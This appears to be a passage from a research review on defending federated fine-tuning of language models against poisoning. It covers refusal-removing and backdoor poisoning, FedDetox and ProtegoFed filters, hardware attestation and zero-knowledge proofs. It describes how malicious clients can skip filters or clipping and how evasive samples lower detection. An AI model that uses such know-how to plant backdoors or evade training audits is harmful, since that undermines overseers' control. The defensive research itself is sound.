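The difference from Ye and colleagues' results may come from the repair data. Ye and colleagues' server mixed ordinary requests and helpful answers with the safety samples, whereas Li and colleagues used only conversations from a harmlessness dataset. The two teams also measured different things. A chat benchmark could miss a loss of medical or mathematical accuracy, so the small fall in chat quality doesn't prove that a mixed repair set preserves specialist skills. An operator could include examples of the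 federation's own task in the repair set, then test the model on that task before and after the repair. Neither team compared a mixed set with a safety-only one on the same model, which would be the most useful way to find out how much of the performance loss is avoidable.

### How likely poisoning is in practice

Some researchers think the threat is exaggerated. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2022) argued in *Back to the Drawing Board* that poisoning experiments usually give attackers an unrealistically large share of the clients. A production system may have millions of phones, and they considered it realistic for an attacker to control about 0.1% of them or fewer. They found that poisoning at this scale did little harm, even when the server used only simple defences, such as a limit on the size of each update.

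If 1,000 clients take part in a round and each update is limited to size S, one malicious client can move the average by at most S/1,000. In the three-client rounds of the language model experiments, one malicious client can move it by up to S/3, about 333 times as far. The smallest share of malicious clients in those experiments was one in 15, or about 7%, far above the 0.1% in the 1,000-client example.

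The argument probably carries over to a chat model trained on millions of phones, at least for attacks that depend on a client's weight in the average. It carries over less well to the federations that are practical for large models today. Tao and colleagues' least demanding set-up needed over 20 GB of graphics memory, so the clients would probably be hospitals and companies. If there are ten of them, one bad client makes up 10% of the group. When Ye and colleagues tested that case, the score on the refusal-phrase test fell from 79.0% to 54.8%. Contracts and reputations make a hospital less likely to attack its partners on purpose, but they don't stop an intruder or a careless contractor from spoiling its data.

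The kind of harm also differs. Shejwalkar and colleagues studied attacks meant to lower a model's overall accuracy, mostly on image classifiers. An operator would notice a large drop in accuracy during ordinary testing. A loss of refusals is easier to miss because chat scores can rise at the same time, as they did in Tao and colleagues' simulation.

Defences that assume bad updates are a minority do not protect against honest mistakes that many clients share. If seven of ten hospitals copy the same over-cautious guideline on medication doses, their updates form the majority. Krum would then favour those seven and might discard updates from the three hospitals whose samples were right.

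## Checks on the client's device and proofs about its data

The server's operator can't read a client's samples, but the client can check them itself. Suppose a hospital reports that it ran the agreed filter over its 2,000 refusal samples and removed 12. Before relying on this report, the operator needs to know three things:

1. whether the filter ran
2. whether it ran on the samples that the hospital then trained on
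3. whether the filter can recognise a bad sample.

A hospital could run the filter on last year's file and train on this year's. It could also follow the agreement exactly but use a filter that misses every wrong refusal. Special hardware and cryptographic proofs can help establish that a filter ran and which samples it read. Finding out whether the filter works requires testing it on samples already known to be good or bad.

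### A safety filter small enough for a phone

The safety classifier Llama Guard 3 has 8 billion parameters, too many for most phones. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FedDetox*, used it to train a much smaller classifier, MobileBERT, which has 25 million. In this technique, called distillation, a small student model learns to reproduce the probabilities of a large teacher model:

loss = α · T² · KL(student, teacher) + (1 − α) · CE(label, student)

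KL measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and CE measures how far they are from the correct label. T softens both sets of probabilities, and α sets the balance between KL and CE. If the teacher gives a prompt a 60% chance of being unsafe, the student learns that the prompt is borderline, which the label "unsafe" alone would not convey. The label corrects the student where the teacher missed an unsafe prompt. The training set had more than 14,000 prompts, 40% of them malicious.

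Each client runs the small classifier on its prompts before training. When the probability that a prompt is unsafe exceeds a threshold, the client builds a preference pair from it, with a stock refusal as the preferred response and the client's original response as the rejected one.

Zhu and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with ten simulated clients, two of which took part in each of 100 rounds. The clients held about 16,000 prompts, 40% of them harmful and paired with responses that complied.

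| Measure | Original model | Trained without the filter | Trained with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered (AdvBench) | 10.8% | 30.8% | 14.0% |
| Known jailbreak prompts that worked | 83.6% | 78.5% | 74.8% |
| Automated jailbreak attempts that worked | 67.0% | 77.0% | 61.0% |
| Unsafe XSTest prompts answered | 24.0% | 44.0% | 25.0% |
| Safe XSTest prompts refused | 7.2% | 2.8% | 5.6% |

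The filter prevented most of the damage on plain harmful requests. The model was vulnerable to jailbreaks from the start and remained so. The automated test covered only 100 harmful questions, so the improvement from 67% to 61% could be due to chance.

Most of the benefit came from the new refusals. When clients only deleted the flagged samples, the model still answered 25.6% of the AdvBench requests. Replacing the samples with refusals lowered this to 14.0%. Training on the replacements also taught a version of Qwen without safety training to refuse. It answered 62.8% of the requests before federated training and 15.8% afterwards.

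The paper describes the loss of general ability as minimal, which fits two of its three tests. On the third, TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common falsehoods, the model scored 45.8% after training on benign data alone and 33.9% with the harmful data. The filter raised the score to 38.9%, recovering less than half of the loss.

### When the filter writes refusals

A false positive does more harm here than in an ordinary filter, which would only discard a good sample. Each false positive becomes a refusal sample that nobody reviews, with the client's helpful answer as the rejected response, so training pushes the model away from that answer.

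Zhu and colleagues do not report the classifier's error rates. Their filtered model refused fewer safe XSTest prompts than the original model, which is reassuring, but 40% of their training prompts were harmful. If only 1% of 16,000 prompts were harmful, a classifier that detected 90% of those and wrongly flagged 2% of the rest would create 144 correct refusals and about 317 wrong ones.

Because all the clients run the same classifier, they would all share its mistakes. Robust aggregation wouldn't remove the resulting updates, since they would come from most clients.

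The classifier also reads only the prompt. If a clinic's training data includes a refusal to answer a harmless question about medication doses, the classifier will probably judge the question safe and leave the wrong refusal in the data.

FedDetox is for clients that don't know their data contains harmful samples. A malicious client can skip the filter, and nothing in the method would alert the server.

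### Poisoned samples held by honest clients

Honest clients can also hold poisoned samples that someone else planted. A company might collect conversations from its users, for instance, without knowing that one of them wrote some to create a backdoor. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ProtegoFed*, developed a way for such clients to find these samples together:

1. Each client computes the gradient of each sample for one small adapter matrix in the last layer. It then applies a discrete cosine transform, which separates smooth patterns from fine detail and is also part of JPEG image compression.
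2. The client groups samples with similar results and sends the server the average of its largest group.
3. The server groups these averages in the same way and returns the average of the largest group.
4. Each client groups its samples again with the server's average included, and keeps only the samples that fall into the same group as that average.

The method relies on the fact that a backdoor links many different inputs to one output. Models learn this simple rule faster than they learn ordinary answers, and the rule leaves a smoother pattern in the gradients.

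The server's average helps clients whose data is mostly poisoned, because their largest group of samples is poisoned. In one test, two different attackers had poisoned 70% of the samples on 60% of the clients. The clients found 11% of the poisoned samples on their own and 99% with the server's average. The method fails if poisoned samples outnumber clean ones on every client.

In the main tests, 10% of the samples held by each of 25 clients were poisoned. Across four question-answering datasets and four kinds of backdoor, the method found 92% to 100% of the poisoned samples, and the final model never produced the planted output. With Krum, the backdoor still worked at least 74% of the time in 13 of the 16 tests, which is unsurprising because every client's update carried it. The check ran before training and took about 13 seconds, or around 1% of the training time.

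In the worst of the 16 tests, the published scores imply that about a quarter of the removed samples were clean. When no data was poisoned, filtering lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Against samples designed to escape the method, detection fell to 62%, but the backdoor in those samples hardly worked even without a filter.

Like FedDetox, ProtegoFed needs clients to cooperate. When 40% of clients were malicious, the honest ones still found over 99% of their own poisoned samples, but the backdoor worked 40% of the time in the combined model. Adding a server-side check of the updates reduced the backdoor's success rate to zero.

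Zhao and colleagues did not test the method on refusals. A set of refusals that repeats one stock sentence also links many inputs to one output, so the method might remove good refusals as suspected poison. The replacement samples from FedDetox would be such a set.

### What trusted hardware can attest

If the operator can't assume that clients cooperate, the client's hardware can provide evidence about which program ran. A typical attestation works as follows:

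1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip and publishes a certificate for the matching public key.
2. The chip loads the filter into a protected area of memory that the device's owner can't read or alter.
3. The chip computes a hash of the program. A hash is a short code that a fixed formula derives from a file, and changing one character of the file gives a completely different code.
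4. The server sends a random number, so that the client can't reuse an old attestation.
5. The chip signs the hash and the random number with its secret key.
6. The server checks the signature with the public key, then compares the hash with that of the agreed filter.

If everything matches, the server can confirm that the agreed filter ran, provided the chip has no exploitable flaw and the manufacturer is trustworthy. The server still can't tell which samples the filter read. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* that trusted hardware alone can't settle disputes about which data someone used.

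A single protected program could narrow that gap by filtering the samples, training on those that pass and signing the resulting update. The server could then verify that the update came only from samples the filter had accepted. But the client would still choose what to feed into the program and could leave out real records or invent new ones. Google's keyboard system is similarly vulnerable to fake clients.

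Hardware can also attest a fact about the data. *Laminator* (2024) describes a signature that covers two items together, the hash of a dataset and the value of a property such as its gender ratio:

signature( hash(dataset), property )

For the invented set of medicine questions, the property could be the two refusal rates, 56% for deaf patients and 22% for the others. The operator would learn about the gap without reading the questions, though the gap alone wouldn't prove unequal treatment. If a later attestation about training contains the same dataset hash, the operator also knows that the figures describe the data used in training.

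*Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning* (2023) describes ways to establish such a property without special hardware. In one, the client splits each number into two random-looking parts, so 1 might become 738 and −737, and sends each part to a server run by a different company. Neither company can read the data, but the servers can compute the property together. In another, a trained classifier infers the property from the parameters in the model's first layer. A hybrid method combines the two.

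### Zero-knowledge proofs and the size of an update

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The usual illustration has a colour-blind verifier with a red ball and a green ball that look the same to her. She puts them behind her back, decides whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks the prover whether she swapped them. A prover who sees the colours always answers correctly, while one who is guessing is right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly 20 rounds in a row is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the verifier is convinced that the colours differ, but she hasn't learned which ball is red.

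For an update, the client first sends a commitment, a code that fixes the update's values without revealing them. It then proves that the hidden values satisfy a condition, such as

u₁² + u₂² + … + u_d² ≤ S²

A proof that the update's length is at most the limit S would close a gap in secure aggregation, where a malicious client can skip the clipping step.

The proof doesn't show what the update teaches the model. The updates (3, 4) and (−3, −4) both have a length of 5, so both pass when S is 5. If one makes the model more willing to answer questions about medication doses, the other will tend to make it less willing. Ye and colleagues found that unsafe updates resembled honest ones, so an operator shouldn't expect to tell them apart by length.

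To learn more about the content, the operator needs a proof about the samples or about how the model behaves.

### Fixing the dataset before the audit

A client can commit to a whole dataset with a single hash. It hashes each sample, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash, called the root, remains. To show later that a sample belongs to the dataset, the client provides the sample and the few other hashes needed to recompute the root. For 2,000 samples, that takes 11 hashes.

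This would help with on-site audits of hospitals. If a hospital sends the root before an outside auditor draws 59 sample numbers at random, it can't replace the chosen samples with better ones. However, the hospital could still commit to a good dataset and train on a different one.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) address that problem in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. They define a proof of training data as a protocol that lets a trainer convince a verifier of which data produced a set of model weights. The trainer hands over a transcript containing the data, the training code and settings, and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training).

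The trainer must derive the random seed for the run from the data:

seed = H( H(d₁), H(d₂), … , H(dₙ), r )

Here H is a hash function, d₁ to dₙ are the samples and r is a small random number chosen by the trainer. The seed determines the model's starting weights and the order of the samples. Changing one character in one sample produces a different seed and an unrelated order. If the trainer later claimed to have used other data, the checkpoints would not match the order those data produce.

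To see whether they fit, the verifier measures how well each checkpoint has memorised a sample:

memorisation = average loss on unseen samples − loss on this sample

If the average loss is 3.2 and the loss on the sample is 2.9, the value is 0.3. Choi and colleagues found that, on average, memorisation peaked at the first checkpoint after the model had trained on a sample and then faded. They found the same pattern in published models of up to 1 billion parameters. Looking at 1% of the samples takes about 1.3% as much computation as the original training. If one stretch of training looks suspicious, the verifier can repeat it from the previous checkpoint and compare the results, allowing for small differences between computers.

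The tests caught every published way of faking a transcript that the researchers tried. They don't catch small additions, and the researchers acknowledge that the tests can't yet detect an inserted backdoor. In the main experiment, the model processed about 490 million tokens between checkpoints, and the smallest addition tested was 5% of that. Fifty poisoned samples of 200 tokens each would be about 0.002% of the tokens between checkpoints.

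Fine-tuning runs are much smaller than pretraining runs, so a verifier might be able to repeat the whole run. The average job in Egler and colleagues' study cost $120. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) considers repeating the training to check that a developer used no other dataset, but notes that developers may be reluctant to reveal their transcripts for commercial reasons.

A hospital would have a stronger reason to refuse, because the verifier has to see the data. Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on an isolated computer system that both sides trust. Their protocol also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the training data isn't known in advance, so it would leave out part of many assistants' safety training.

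### Proofs at the scale of language models

A zero-knowledge proof of training would let the verifier check the run without seeing the data, but the computation it requires is an obstacle. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares its system with several earlier ones, including a 2023 protocol from Garg and colleagues and two systems from 2024, ZKAudit and Kaizen.

| System | What the proof covers | Model size | Time to produce the proof |
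|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | A training run | 1,000 parameters | 600 seconds |
| ZKAudit | One training step | 3.5 million | 328 seconds |
| Kaizen | One training step | 10.1 million | 882 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | One test of a finished model | 1.1 to 1.5 billion | 41 to 59 seconds |

At Kaizen's speed, proving a run of 1,000 steps would take about 245 hours, even for a model less than a hundredth the size of the language models in the last row.

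Akgül and colleagues report much faster proofs of fine-tuning with LoRA adapters, at 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step. A client that trains for ten steps per round would need about three to five minutes. The client could also use the proof to show that no more than an agreed share of its samples came from one source. These are the team's own figures, and they are surprisingly low next to Kaizen's. Parts of the paper also cover unrelated subjects such as Wi-Fi sensing, so the results need independent confirmation before anyone relies on them.

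*ZKPROV* (2025) uses signed information about an authorised dataset to link a model's answers to training on that dataset, without proving every training step. The verifier must trust that whoever authorised the data reviewed the samples properly.

In the October 2026 protocol from Liang and colleagues, the trainer proves a hidden model's score on test texts, rather than trying to prove anything about its training data. The trainer commits to the finished model before the auditor chooses the texts, so the trainer can't adjust the model to suit the test. The score can measure the probability the model assigns to a given set of refusals.

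Producing a proof took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters, and checking one took less than half a second. Committing to one of the smaller models took another two to three and a half minutes, but the trainer only has to do this once per model. These timings are sums of separate measurements of the main operations on made-up numbers, so a complete proof for a real model may take longer.

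In principle, a federated client could use this kind of proof to show how its hidden update changes the model's behaviour. The operator would choose 100 harmless questions about medication doses, and the client would prove how likely the updated model is to answer each one helpfully. At 41 to 59 seconds per question, this would take 68 to 98 minutes on the data-centre graphics card that Liang and colleagues used. A hospital might manage that for a final audit, but phones could not. The result would also cover only the questions the operator chose.

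A client could likewise prove that a filter had accepted every sample in its committed dataset. Proofs for the smallest model in the study, with 125 million parameters, took 15.7 seconds per text, so 2,000 samples would take almost nine hours. A smaller classifier like MobileBERT should need less time. But a valid proof would show only that the filter had accepted the samples, which could include wrong refusals it failed to recognise.

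### Signed records for data held in one place

A curator who holds all the data can read it without a proof, but still needs to know where each sample came from and who changed it. In 2023, developers gave outsiders little help with this. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) observes that developers' published claims about training data tended to be general and impossible to verify, especially for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

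Government guidance now asks for more. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with other American agencies and partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends several records and checks:

- hashes, to detect changes to the data in storage or transit
- digital signatures on the original data, including data for fine-tuning and alignment
- a further signature from each person who revises the data
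- a signed log of changes that allows new entries but no edits to old ones
- formal certification from suppliers that their data contains no known compromised material.

A contributor makes a digital signature with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Suppose a curator finds this invented record:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Prompt | How long can I keep cooked rice in the fridge? |
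| Response | I'm sorry, I can't give advice that could affect your health. |
| Contributor | Contractor 17 |
| Hash | Matches the stored text |
| Signature | Valid |

The record proves that someone with contractor 17's key signed this text and that nobody has altered it since. But the refusal was already wrong when it was signed, because the question doesn't warrant one.

If a reviewer replaces the refusal with a useful answer, the log will contain two versions, each with a valid signature. The log would look much the same if a careless reviewer had replaced a useful answer with a refusal. The NSA guidance makes a similar point about content credentials, which are signed information about a file's origin and edits. They don't show whether the content is "true".

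Once someone has recognised the mistake, the curator can use the record to find every other sample that contractor 17 signed and, if the log also covers training runs, every model trained on those samples. Reviewers can then start with that contractor's samples instead of searching the whole dataset.
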